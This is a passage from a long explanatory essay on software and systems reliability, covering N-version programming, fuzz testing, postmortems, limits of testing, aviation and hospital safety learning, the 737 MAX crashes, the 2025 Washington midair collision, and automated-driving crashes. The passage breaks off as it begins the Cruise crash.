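About half of the 45 faults appeared in more than one program. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot one possible arrangement. Some parts of the problem may have been harder than others, so that different people made mistakes in the same places. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which researchers had used and corrected in an earlier study.

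The published counts also allow a calculation of how much voting would have helped. A single program failed on average about 700 times in a million tests. If a vote fails whenever at least two of its three programs do, an average group of three would have failed about 37 times. That is 19 times better than one program, but if the programs had failed independently, the group would have been more than 600 times better. Separate programs therefore help, but a designer who multiplies their failure rates will greatly overestimate the benefit.

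Knight and Leveson's experiment covered a single problem, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson warned against assuming the same result elsewhere, and Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005), in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, still described the question of shared faults as debatable. Cost had limited interest in the method outside safety-critical work. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with it again now that language models can write programs cheaply. However, if the same model writes every version, its tendencies are another possible source of shared faults.

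### Checking inputs and choosing a response

Programmers try to stop bad inputs where data enters a program from a keyboard, a sensor, a file or another computer. They check that each input has the right type and length, falls within a permitted range, and agrees with other available information. The Therac-25's software had no check that the beam settings matched the turntable's position.

In 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a fault in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. One computer could ask another to send back a short message, and the request stated the message's length. OpenSSL did not check this number against the actual length, so an attacker who sent one byte and claimed to have sent 64,000 got back tens of thousands of bytes from the server's memory, which could include passwords. The fix was to discard any request that stated a length greater than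 that of the message it contained. Checks like this depend on a specification of what counts as valid, and learned models usually lack one.

When a check fails or a calculation cannot finish, the program raises an exception, which interrupts its normal work and runs code written to handle the problem. That code might request the input again, use the last good value, cap the number at the largest value allowed, or stop the machine. The right choice depends on what the value is for. Capping the number at 32,767 on Ariane 5 would have done no harm, because nothing needed the result after lift-off. On the Therac-25, a dose sensor at its limit meant nobody knew the dose, so the only safe response was to stop the machine.

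A safe default is the action a system takes when it cannot determine the correct one. In Gothenburg, the signals turned red if the two programs disagreed. When stopping is safe, detecting a disagreement is enough, so two programs are useful even without a vote. This method gives no protection if both programs make the same mistake.

### Fuzz testing

Programmers who write their own tests tend to choose inputs they have already thought about. In 1988, Barton Miller of the University of Wisconsin was using a computer over a telephone line during a thunderstorm, and noise on the line kept crashing the programs he was running. He and his students then wrote a program that fed random characters to common Unix tools. Miller, Fredriksen and So described the results in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (1990). They tested almost 90 tools on seven versions of Unix and crashed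 or hung between a quarter and a third of the tools tested on each version. Typical faults included writing past the end of an array and ignoring a warning that an operation had failed.

The method, called fuzz testing, takes little effort because the tester counts any crash or hang as a failure and does not need to know the correct output. Without the correct output to compare against, the method misses faults that let a program keep running but give a wrong answer, as the Therac-25's software did.

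When Miller's group repeated the study in 1995, between 15 and 43 per cent of the tools failed on the commercial systems it tested, and many of the faults it had published five years earlier were still there. In 2020 the failure rates were 12 per cent on Linux, 16 per cent on macOS and 19 per cent on FreeBSD. The mix of tools changed between studies, so the rates do not give a precise trend, but they suggest that publishing a class of fault, along with free software for finding it, is not enough to remove it.

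Random characters rarely get far into a program that expects a particular format. If a file must begin with four specific bytes, a random file has about one chance in four billion of passing the first check. The fuzzer American Fuzzy Lop, which Michał Zalewski released in 2013, records which parts of a program each input reaches, keeps any input that reaches something new, and makes small changes to it. If the program compares the four bytes one at a time, the fuzzer can find each in about 256 attempts, or all four in roughly 1,000. In 2016 Google began running fuzzers of this kind continuously on widely used free software, so they may now test a change that introduces a fault within days.

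### Deliberate failures and blameless postmortems

Large online services run on thousands of servers, and some are always failing. In 2010, Netflix's engineers described Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down randomly chosen servers in the live service to prepare for such failures. It ran during working hours, when people were available to respond. To test a particular failure, engineers choose a measure of normal service, such as how many films customers start each second, and predict that it will hold steady. They begin with a small part of the service and stop if the measure drops.

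Injecting faults into a live service can reveal problems that appear only under real traffic, including backups that have stopped working without anyone noticing. Testing Otis's brake on an empty car served the same purpose, but a live service has customers using it during the test. At Netflix, the worst likely result was an interrupted film. Engineers cannot justify the same experiment on a radiation machine during treatment, so they have to inject faults before it treats anyone. Fault injection also tests only the failures that someone thought to cause.

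When a service fails, many software companies write a postmortem, which gives the timeline, the damage, the causes and a list of repairs with a person responsible for each. John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, argued in 2012 that postmortems should be blameless, so that engineers can report their mistakes without fear of punishment, as pilots do to NASA. Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) recommended the same practice.

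In February 2017 an Amazon engineer who meant to remove a few servers from the storage service S3 entered a command incorrectly and removed many more. A large part of the web stopped working for several hours. In a public account that did not name the engineer, Amazon announced that the tool would now remove servers more slowly and would not take any part of the service below its minimum capacity. Amazon also disclosed that it could not update its status page at first because the page depended on S3.

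A company that writes its own postmortem still has the conflict of interest that AECL had. It chooses what to investigate and what to publish, and customers usually cannot check either choice.

### Should programs accept malformed messages?

In 1980 Jon Postel, who edited many of the internet's technical standards, advised programmers to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. The standards were young and often ambiguous, and strangers were writing programs that had to work together. If programs had rejected every slightly incorrect message, much of the early network would not have worked. Customers also tend to blame the program that rejects a message, even when the sender made the mistake.

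Martin Thomson and David Schinazi set out the opposing case in RFC 9413, *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, which the Internet Architecture Board published in 2023. If receivers quietly accept a malformed message, the sender's programmers never learn of the fault, and their software goes on sending such messages. New receivers then have to accept them too, or their users will complain. Eventually programmers must copy years of undocumented mistakes, and correcting the original fault would break other people's software. Thomson and Schinazi want programs to reject such messages visibly and early, while the fault is still easy to fix, and people to keep the standard up to date.

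Tolerance also creates a security problem, because two programs may interpret the same malformed message differently. If one is a filter and the other a server, an attacker can write a message that the filter parses as harmless but the server parses as harmful.

Rejecting a faulty message can do more damage than the fault. Under the internet's original rules for routing traffic, a router that received a malformed announcement had to close its connection to the sender, and so lost every good route it had learned from that sender along with the bad one. In August 2010 researchers sent out an unusual but valid announcement. Some Cisco routers corrupted it before passing it on, and their neighbours closed the connections, which disrupted traffic to thousands of network addresses. Under a revised standard published in 2015, routers in most such cases drop the affected routes and keep the connection.

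On the web, the stricter XHTML format required browsers to refuse pages with errors, but most page authors did not adopt it properly. The HTML5 standard instead specified exactly how every browser must interpret a malformed page. Tolerating errors causes less trouble when everyone does it the same way, since nobody has to guess. For programs that can be updated, Thomson and Schinazi have the better argument, provided the program rejects only the faulty part of an input and reports it. A device that nobody can update may have to tolerate more errors.

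### How quickly repair reduces failures

Fuzzing, fault injection and postmortems all end in repairs, and each repair should make the next failure rarer. In 1964 James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, found a regular pattern in test records for several of the company's machines. The total number of failures N after t hours of operation followed:

N(t) = K × t^(1 − α)

K depends on how unreliable the machine is at the start, and α on how well engineers find and remove the causes. The failure rate at time t is then:

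r(t) = (1 − α) × K × t^(−α)

If α is 0.5, the rate falls with the square root of the operating time, so four times the exposure halves it. With K equal to 1, the figures are:

| Hours of operation | Failures so far | Current failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | One in 200 hours |
| 40,000 | 200 | One in 400 hours |
| 160,000 | 400 | One in 800 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | One in 2,000 hours |

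A tenfold improvement takes a hundred times the exposure and, in this example, 900 more failures. That may be acceptable for a program that occasionally loses a document, but not for one that kills someone each time it fails. Running many copies accumulates the hours faster but does not reduce the number of failures needed. The model also only describes a pattern in past data, and its predictions depend on engineers repairing faults to the same standard, repairs causing few regressions, and people using the machine in the same way.

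Edward Adams of IBM offered evidence for why progress slows in *Optimizing Preventive Service of Software Products* (1984). He studied failure records for several large IBM programs and estimated how often each fault would affect one customer. About a third of the faults would each affect a single customer once in about 5,000 years of operation. A small share of the faults caused most of the failures.

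Engineers find the frequent faults first, so most of the remaining ones are rare. If a program contains 1,000 faults that each cause a failure once in 5,000 years of use, one customer will have a failure about every five years, and removing a single fault will reduce the failure rate by 0.1 per cent. If 10,000 customers use the program, they will report about 2,000 such failures a year, many of which no engineer has seen before. Adams advised customers against installing every available repair in advance, because a repair might introduce a worse fault than the one it removed. That advice concerned accidental failures and does not carry over to security faults, because an attacker who knows about a rare fault can trigger it at will.

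### What testing cannot establish

A program that has run for n hours without failing may still contain faults. If failures occur at a constant rate of r per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn). When r equals 3/n, that probability is e^(−3), or about 5 per cent. A program with a higher failure rate would be less likely to pass the test, so engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below 3/n.

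AECL's quality assurance manager told users that the Therac-25's software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but later clarified that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if no dangerous failures had occurred in that time, the record would support only a claim that the rate of such failures was below one per 900 hours.

To show that a system fails less than once per billion hours, a common target for aircraft systems, engineers must run it for three billion hours without a failure. That would take one machine about 340,000 years, or 10,000 machines running at once about 34 years. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. If engineers repair the fault, the result is a new program, so strictly the count starts again. The test conditions must also resemble real use, and the Ariane 4 flights did not resemble those of Ariane 5.

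In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli asked whether a model of improvement through repair could shorten the test. They used data from an earlier experiment in which one program's chance of failing on an input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent over six recorded stages of repair. They fitted a line to the data in which each repair cut the probability to about a quarter, a far faster improvement than in Duane's model. To reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight, with ten inputs a second, engineers would still have to remove 23 faults. Each fault would take about four times as long to find as the one before, so finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing at normal speed.

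N-version programming does not avoid the problem. Engineers could test each version to a moderate standard, but showing that the versions almost never fail together would require as much testing as before. Knight and Leveson's results make it unreasonable to assume that joint failures are that rare.

The limit is less severe for systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same standard takes 16 days. They regarded this case as unrealistic for the fast control systems they were studying, since slow systems usually need longer for each calculation. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that measurement is possible in at least one useful case, though not practical for every system, and that engineers who merely follow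 a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are fairly modest.

Engineers who need more assurance than testing can provide have to rely on other evidence. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* recommends designing life-critical systems so that they can be checked mathematically, which is feasible only if the design is suited to it and has few interacting parts. A proof can cover inputs that no tester would try, but it shows only that the program meets its specification, not that the specification is safe. The Ariane 5 unit's specification required it to shut down.

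## How much industries have learned from accidents, and where they failed to

If engineers repair the cause of each failure, a system should become safer the longer people use it. Airlines offer the best long record for checking this, because fatal crashes are hard to hide and authorities in most countries count them. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology divided the number of boardings worldwide by the number of passengers who died in accidents or deliberate attacks. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* gives their results:

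| Period | Boardings per passenger death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

Airline passengers' risk of dying in a crash has roughly halved every decade. Fatal crashes are now so rare that a single one can greatly change the figures. In the two safest of the study's three groups of countries, 153 passengers died between 2018 and 2022, about one for every 80 million boardings. Of those, 123 were on one China Eastern flight. Without that crash, the rate would have been about one death for every 400 million boardings.

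IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted eight fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. They killed 394 people on board, twice the five-year average, but more than three-quarters of the dead were on two aircraft. At the average rate for 2021–2025, one fatal accident in 5.6 million flights, about seven would be expected in that many flights, so the count of eight does not suggest that flying has become more dangerous.

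Progress is harder to see in the count of all accidents, including those that only damaged the aircraft. IATA gives an average of 1.27 accidents per million flights over the past five years and 1.31 over the past ten. This is partly because IATA has not raised its $1 million damage threshold since 2005, so inflation brings milder accidents into the count.

### The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's claim

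Between July 1994 and January 1997, US airlines had 13 major fatal accidents, which killed 841 people. The government, airlines, manufacturers and unions then formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which set out to cut the risk of fatal accidents by 80 per cent in ten years. Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part, describes its method in AeroSafety World (2007).

CAST's first study group studied ten well-documented crashes in which crews flew a working aircraft into the ground. The group listed what went wrong at each step and proposed 106 possible remedies. A second group ranked the remedies by effect, cost and practicality and narrowed them to eight projects. Other groups did the same for other kinds of accident.

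To measure the benefit, CAST's analysts scored each past accident by severity, estimated how much each project would have reduced the risk of that accident, and tracked how widely airlines had adopted the project. For example, a crash that killed everyone on board counts as one full planeload. If a warning system would have had a 60 per cent chance of preventing that crash, and half the fleet has the system, it removes 0.3 of a planeload. These estimates added up to a 73 per cent reduction in risk by the end of the 2007 fiscal year.

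That figure is an expert estimate of how the projects would have affected past accidents, not a measured fall in deaths. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* reports that fatality risk fell 83 per cent from 1998 to 2008, and credits CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan*, on the aviation safety reference site SKYbrary, attributes an 83 per cent fall to CAST's projects without mentioning the other factors.

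Some of the improvement may also have been luck, because the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) started after an unusually bad run of crashes, and such runs tend to end on their own. But the improvement lasted too long to be only luck. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no US airline crash killed more than one passenger. CAST's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 65 fatal or aircraft-destroying accidents over 23 years, with a combined fatality risk equal to losing 13.9 full planeloads of people.

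### Learning, technology and training

Nobody has clearly established how much of the improvement in safety came from learning from accidents, how much from better machines and how much from better training. Barnett suggests all three contributed, but his figures do not separate their effects.

Passengers in Barnett's third group of countries were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the first. Airlines everywhere buy from the same few manufacturers, so aircraft design alone cannot explain a gap that large. Older fleets, worse airports and weaker regulators could all contribute.

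Investigation does not fully explain the gap in accident rates between regions either. IATA found that countries had completed only 63 per cent of the accident reports required under Annex 13 for 2019–2023. African countries completed the smallest share, 19 per cent, and African airlines have the highest accident rate. But the former Soviet states in IATA's figures completed the largest share, 81 per cent, and their airlines' accident rate is well above the world average. North Asia completed 67 per cent and has the lowest accident rate.

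Baker, Qiang and colleagues examined NTSB reports on 558 mishaps to US airlines between 1983 and 2002. The share involving pilot error fell from 42 to 25 per cent. The overall mishap rate stayed fairly stable, so mishaps without pilot error became about 30 per cent more common. The decline in pilot error could reflect better training, but also cockpit equipment that gave pilots better information.

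Industries often build the lessons of accidents into new equipment. After TWA Flight 514 hit a ridge in 1974, the FAA required airliners to carry a device that warns crews when they are too close to the ground. A later version compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain, so it can warn of a mountain ahead. In early 2009, the Flight Safety Foundation (2009) reported that no aircraft with a working system of this kind had ever flown into terrain. That was no longer true by 2012, when the crew of a Sukhoi airliner on a demonstration flight in Indonesia dismissed the warnings and hit a mountain. Engineers learned from crashes what to build, and advances in electronics made it possible, so the lives saved can't be clearly credited to one or the other.

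### What organisations learn from their own failures

If airlines learn from their own accidents, those with more instructive accidents should improve faster. *Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) tested this on US airlines from 1983 to 1997, measuring learning as a fall in an airline's rate of accidents and incidents and controlling for other influences.

One study found that airlines improved more when their earlier accidents and incidents had varied causes. An airline executive interviewed for the study described two events at his company. A pilot had taken off without having the ice removed, and a mechanic had forgotten to replace covers on the engines, which then lost their oil. The events looked unrelated until the airline found that both men had been hurrying to keep flights on time. If the airline had instead had two icing accidents, it might have blamed the pilots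 and looked no further.

The benefit appeared mainly at specialist airlines. Generalists, which are more complex organisations, improved instead through other airlines' experience and general advances in technology. The study shows a correlation, and the variety of causes depends partly on how thoroughly investigators looked. Older figures that Haunschild and Sullivan reprint suggest that much of the improvement was shared across airlines. All eleven large airlines with data for both 1957–60 and the early 1980s cut their accident rates, by about 40 to 97 per cent.

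Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai reported in *Failing to Learn?* (2010) that organisations that launch rockets into orbit learned more from failed launches than from successful ones. The more failures an organisation had experienced, the more likely its next launch was to succeed. Knowledge gained from success also faded faster than knowledge gained from failure, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010).

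Launch data may overstate how much organisations learn from failure. Organisations that fail repeatedly may stop launching, which leaves the better learners in the data, and results may improve after a cluster of failures by chance alone. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* points out that studies of historical records mostly find that organisations learn from failure, while researchers who interview managers find so many obstacles that any learning is surprising.

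Researchers who study forgetting often treat knowledge as a stock that leaks:

K(t) = λ × K(t − 1) + q(t)

An organisation's knowledge can be modelled as the fraction that survives from the previous month plus the experience gained in the current one. Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple fitted a model of this kind to the building of American Liberty ships in the Second World War. In 1990 they estimated that about 75 per cent of a yard's knowledge survived each month, which would leave 3 per cent after a year without new experience. Peter Thompson re-examined the shipbuilding in 2007 and estimated a loss of about 4 to 6 per cent a month, which would leave half to two-thirds over the same period.

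Both estimates concern the labour needed to build a ship, so they don't measure how quickly people forget accidents. They do suggest why it matters whether an organisation relies on people to remember a lesson or builds it into equipment. A boiler plate of the right thickness keeps working after everyone has forgotten why the code requires it. Lessons that depend on memory are less secure because staff leave and managers change priorities, as NASA's did in the 17 years between Challenger and Columbia.

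### Why hospitals gained less

Hospitals borrowed the investigation methods of other industries but gained much less from them. In 1997 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, began requiring a root cause analysis after certain serious events, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body. A small team reconstructs what happened and keeps asking why until it reaches causes the hospital can correct.

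The US veterans' health service, whose patient safety centre was run by the former astronaut James Bagian, ranked possible corrections by strength. Strong actions change equipment or buildings so that people cannot easily make the mistake. Weaker ones tell staff to be careful, through training, a new policy or a warning label.

Hospitals mostly respond to accidents with weaker remedies. In 2018, Peter Hibbert and colleagues examined 227 accident reviews from the Australian state of Victoria. Of the 1,137 recommendations, 8 per cent were strong, 44 per cent medium and 48 per cent weak. In 2017, Kathryn Kellogg and colleagues studied eight years of reviews at an American teaching hospital. Training was the most common remedy, and the same kinds of event kept happening even after repeated reviews.

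Measured results are mixed. Christopher Landrigan and colleagues reviewed 2,341 admissions to ten North Carolina hospitals between 2002 and 2007 and found about 25 harms per 100 admissions, with no significant decline. Noel Eldridge and colleagues found improvement across the United States in later years. Among patients admitted with heart attacks, adverse events fell from 218 per 1,000 in 2010 to 139 in 2019. Hospitals were also changing treatments and running campaigns against infections in those years, and the study does not show that root cause analysis contributed.

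One drug error helps explain why the remedies are weak. Vincristine, a cancer drug, is safe when injected into a vein but almost always fatal when injected into the spine. In January 2001 doctors in Nottingham injected it into the spine of Wayne Jowett, an 18-year-old patient, and he died a month later. Doctors elsewhere had made the same mistake many times since the 1960s. The strong remedy is a spinal needle that does not fit an ordinary syringe. A hospital can retrain its doctors but cannot redesign syringes, and an international standard for incompatible spinal connectors appeared only in 2016.

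A hospital that reviews its own accident has the same conflict of interest an airline would have, and it usually keeps the findings private. A particular error may happen at each hospital only once in ten years, too rarely for staff to notice a pattern. Because patients are already ill, a death caused by treatment may not look like an accident. In 2017, England created an independent body to investigate health care accidents, seventy years after countries began to agree on rules for investigating aviation accidents.

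Some of these weaknesses appear in other industries. ESReDA's *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015) lists unreported events, analyses that stop at direct causes, and poor follow-up on recommendations. Carroll and Fahlbruch (2011) reviewed more than a decade of experience with methods for learning from incidents and judged that the methods' promises "were only partly kept".

### The 737 MAX between two crashes

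Aviation had independent investigators and powerful regulators, which hospitals lacked, but two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft still crashed less than five months apart for much the same reason. The first, Lion Air Flight 610, crashed into the sea off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward. They tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already climbing steeply. Boeing added a program called MCAS, which countered this by moving the tailplane to push the nose down. It acted when a vane on the side of the fuselage showed too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two vanes, but MCAS used only one at a time, so one false reading could set it off.

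In the original design, MCAS needed a second signal, from an accelerometer, and could move the tailplane by only 0.6 degrees. Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds, dropped the second signal and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could also act again a few seconds after the pilots had corrected it. Boeing assumed that crews would quickly recognise a malfunction and switch off the tailplane's electric motor. But in a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and called the result catastrophic. Airlines' pilot manuals did not explain MCAS.

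The Lion Air aircraft had a replacement vane that read about 21 degrees too high. On the flight before the accident, a different crew had the same failure, switched off the motor and landed safely. They did not record in the maintenance log that they had switched it off, so the next crew received no useful warning from the near miss.

Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November, and the FAA made its instructions mandatory the next day. Boeing and the FAA told pilots to use the existing procedure for a runaway tailplane, but neither named MCAS. The FAA had issued no binding order after the DC-10's cargo door failed in 1972. This time it did, but the order changed what pilots had to do without fixing the fault in the aircraft.

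On 3 December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a design change the Boeing 737 MAX fleet would have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, assuming that 99 crews in 100 responded correctly. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software.

The analysts' forecast averaged one crash every three years, an alarming rate for an airliner, but it covered some 4,800 aircraft over about 45 years. Fewer than 400 were flying that winter, and on the FAA's figures the chance of another such crash in the next three months was only about one in a hundred. That made waiting for the software look reasonable. The estimate depended heavily on how crews would behave, and the only evidence from service came from two crews, one of which had failed to cope.

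On 10 March 2019 a vane on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 gave a false reading soon after take-off, and that single reading again caused MCAS to put an aircraft into a dive. The crew switched off the tailplane motor, as the bulletin instructed, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tailplane with the hand wheel. They turned the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died. Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault for the false reading. The NTSB thought that an object, probably a bird, had struck the vane, and wanted more attention paid to the crew's failure to control their speed.

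The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after most other regulators had done so, and kept it grounded until November 2020. MCAS now compares both vanes and does nothing if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and cannot move the tailplane further than the pilots can counter with the control column. Pilots must also train for the failure in a simulator.

In addition to these design changes, Congress changed the certification process in December 2020 through the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, tightens the FAA's control over company employees who do approval work on its behalf, and calls for more realistic assumptions about how pilots respond. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS and agreed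 to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines.

### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. A year later the National Transportation Safety Board adopted 74 findings and 50 recommendations, according to its *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

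The helicopter was following Route 4, which the FAA had drawn along the east bank of the Potomac, beneath the path of aircraft landing on runway 33. Jennifer Homendy, the board's chairwoman, who gave Congress its full analysis, states in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026) that a helicopter over the bank at the route's 200-foot ceiling would pass about 75 feet below a jet on the normal approach. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

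Several protections failed on the night of the D.C. midair crash. One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, although the tower had enough staff to divide the work. He relied on the helicopter crew to see and avoid the jet. CBS News' *NTSB finds a series of "systemic failures" led to D.C. midair crash* reports that the crew twice said they had the jet in sight, but investigators believe they never saw it. When the controller told the crew to pass behind the jet, someone in the helicopter was pressing a microphone switch, which blocked the key words. The jet's collision warning system alerted its pilots to traffic about 20 seconds before impact. It could not instruct them to climb because its designers had blocked such commands below 900 feet to avoid false alarms.

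People at the airport had known about the danger for years. In May 2013 a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the same area. Controllers formed a working group, which proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4. The FAA did not adopt the proposal, and the group's members recalled getting no explanation. They then asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart. The agency refused because it used the term "hotspots" only for places on the ground. In 2023 a regional air traffic facility asked for fewer arrivals per hour, but its manager told investigators that the request went no higher because it was "too political".

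The FAA also had radar records from January 2018 to February 2025, which showed 348 occasions when a helicopter on Route 1 or Route 4 came within 500 feet of an airliner. Pilots and controllers had reported close calls too, but the FAA had not used the radar records to track them. Another FAA program flagged 874 events around the airport over three years for possible risk. Reviewers mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classified none of the events as a near midair collision.

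The Army knew even less. It did not routinely analyse flight data from its helicopters, and pilots in the brigade had filed no hazard reports in the year before the accident. Three pilots from the helicopter's battalion told investigators they had assumed that staying below the published altitude kept them clear of airliners.

The warnings look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time. Many of the recorded encounters were legal, since a pilot who has another aircraft in sight may fly close to it, and thousands had passed without harm. Each safe encounter made the next seem normal, a pattern Vaughan would recognise. But anyone at the FAA could have found the 75-foot gap without statistics, by comparing the helicopter chart with the approach path. Agency rules required a yearly review of the chart, and the FAA could not produce a record of one.

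Confidential reporting worked, as controllers filed 520 reports about the airport between 2011 and 2023. The managers who had the authority to act then failed to do so. The FAA both regulates air traffic control and runs it, so the controllers' proposals went to the organisation whose route they were criticising. In January 2026 the transport secretary announced a new safety office inside the FAA. AP reports that the board instead recommended an audit by the department's inspector general. The board also asked for an independent panel to review the culture of the air traffic organisation.

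After a near miss in 2013, controllers proposed removing the dangerous part of Route 4 from the FAA's charts. The FAA removed it on 14 March 2025, 44 days after a fatal accident and three days after the NTSB issued an urgent recommendation.

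## Automated driving in open traffic, 2016 to 2026

Air traffic controllers and published routes keep most aircraft apart, but almost anything can turn up on a road. If engineers described a street scene by only 20 features with ten possible values each, they would have 10²⁰ scenes to test. A computer that tested a million scenes a second would need about three million years to test them all.

The list of features would also be incomplete. On California freeways, police sometimes slow traffic by weaving a patrol car across every lane with its lights on. A driver who has never seen this will usually stay behind the patrol car. In 2026 a driverless Waymo taxi tried to pass a patrol car doing this, as Hogan recounts in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

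Engineers cannot list everything a car might meet, so they limit automated driving to stated conditions, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. These conditions are called the system's operational design domain. The limits help only if someone or something enforces them. Uber's test cars in Arizona in 2018 could switch to automated driving only on routes the company had mapped, but Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to keep them out of heavy rain.

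A car that cannot continue safely is supposed to stop safely, for example by pulling over. Whether a stopped car is safe depends on where it stops. During power cuts in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped in San Francisco traffic and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis?* (2026).

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers harm from a system that works as designed but meets a situation it handles badly. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctioning electronic parts. Under ISO 21448, engineers classify situations as safe or hazardous, and as known or unknown. They address known hazards by changing the design or restricting the conditions in which the system operates, and they search for unknown ones through simulation and test driving. Nobody can count the hazards that remain undiscovered, so developers have to judge progress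 partly by how often new ones turn up, though a low rate in Phoenix is weak evidence about the hazards of driving in Boston in winter.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour, with an operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own records:

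| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
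| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane, so the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, with no time left to steer around it; braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds and the car starts to slow gently |

The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. She braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

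Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, and the sensors detected her in plenty of time. But whenever the software changed her classification, it treated her as a new object and stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing unless they were near a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing elsewhere.

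Once the software identified an emergency, it held off braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake hard. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe.

The records allow a rough calculation of how much difference this made. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg. Police found that it could brake at 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity on that road, enough to stop it in about 68 feet. If the car had braked fully at that point, it would have hit her at about 17 miles per hour instead of 39, even if the brakes had taken a quarter of a second to act.

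Uber was relying on the operator to brake, but she was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show. The company had switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, and in autumn 2017 it had cut the operators in each car from two to one. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it had caught 18 operators breaking its rule against phones, yet it rarely checked the videos from inside the cars.

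The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. That ranking is open to question, because people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, and Uber had evidence that this was true of its own operators.

Uber stopped testing the next day and made changes before it resumed in December 2018. The software now kept an object's history when its classification changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and braked hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe. Uber also left the Volvo's own emergency braking on, put a second person back in each car, and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away. It narrowed the operational design domain to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour. In a simulation of the crash, the new software began braking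 more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber ran that simulation itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied, so the result is good evidence about that situation but weaker evidence about others.

The car's system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so the Tempe crash is a clear example of the kind of harm ISO 21448 covers.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

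On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, knocking her into the path of a driverless taxi, and fled. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. It braked but still hit the woman, ran over her and stopped.

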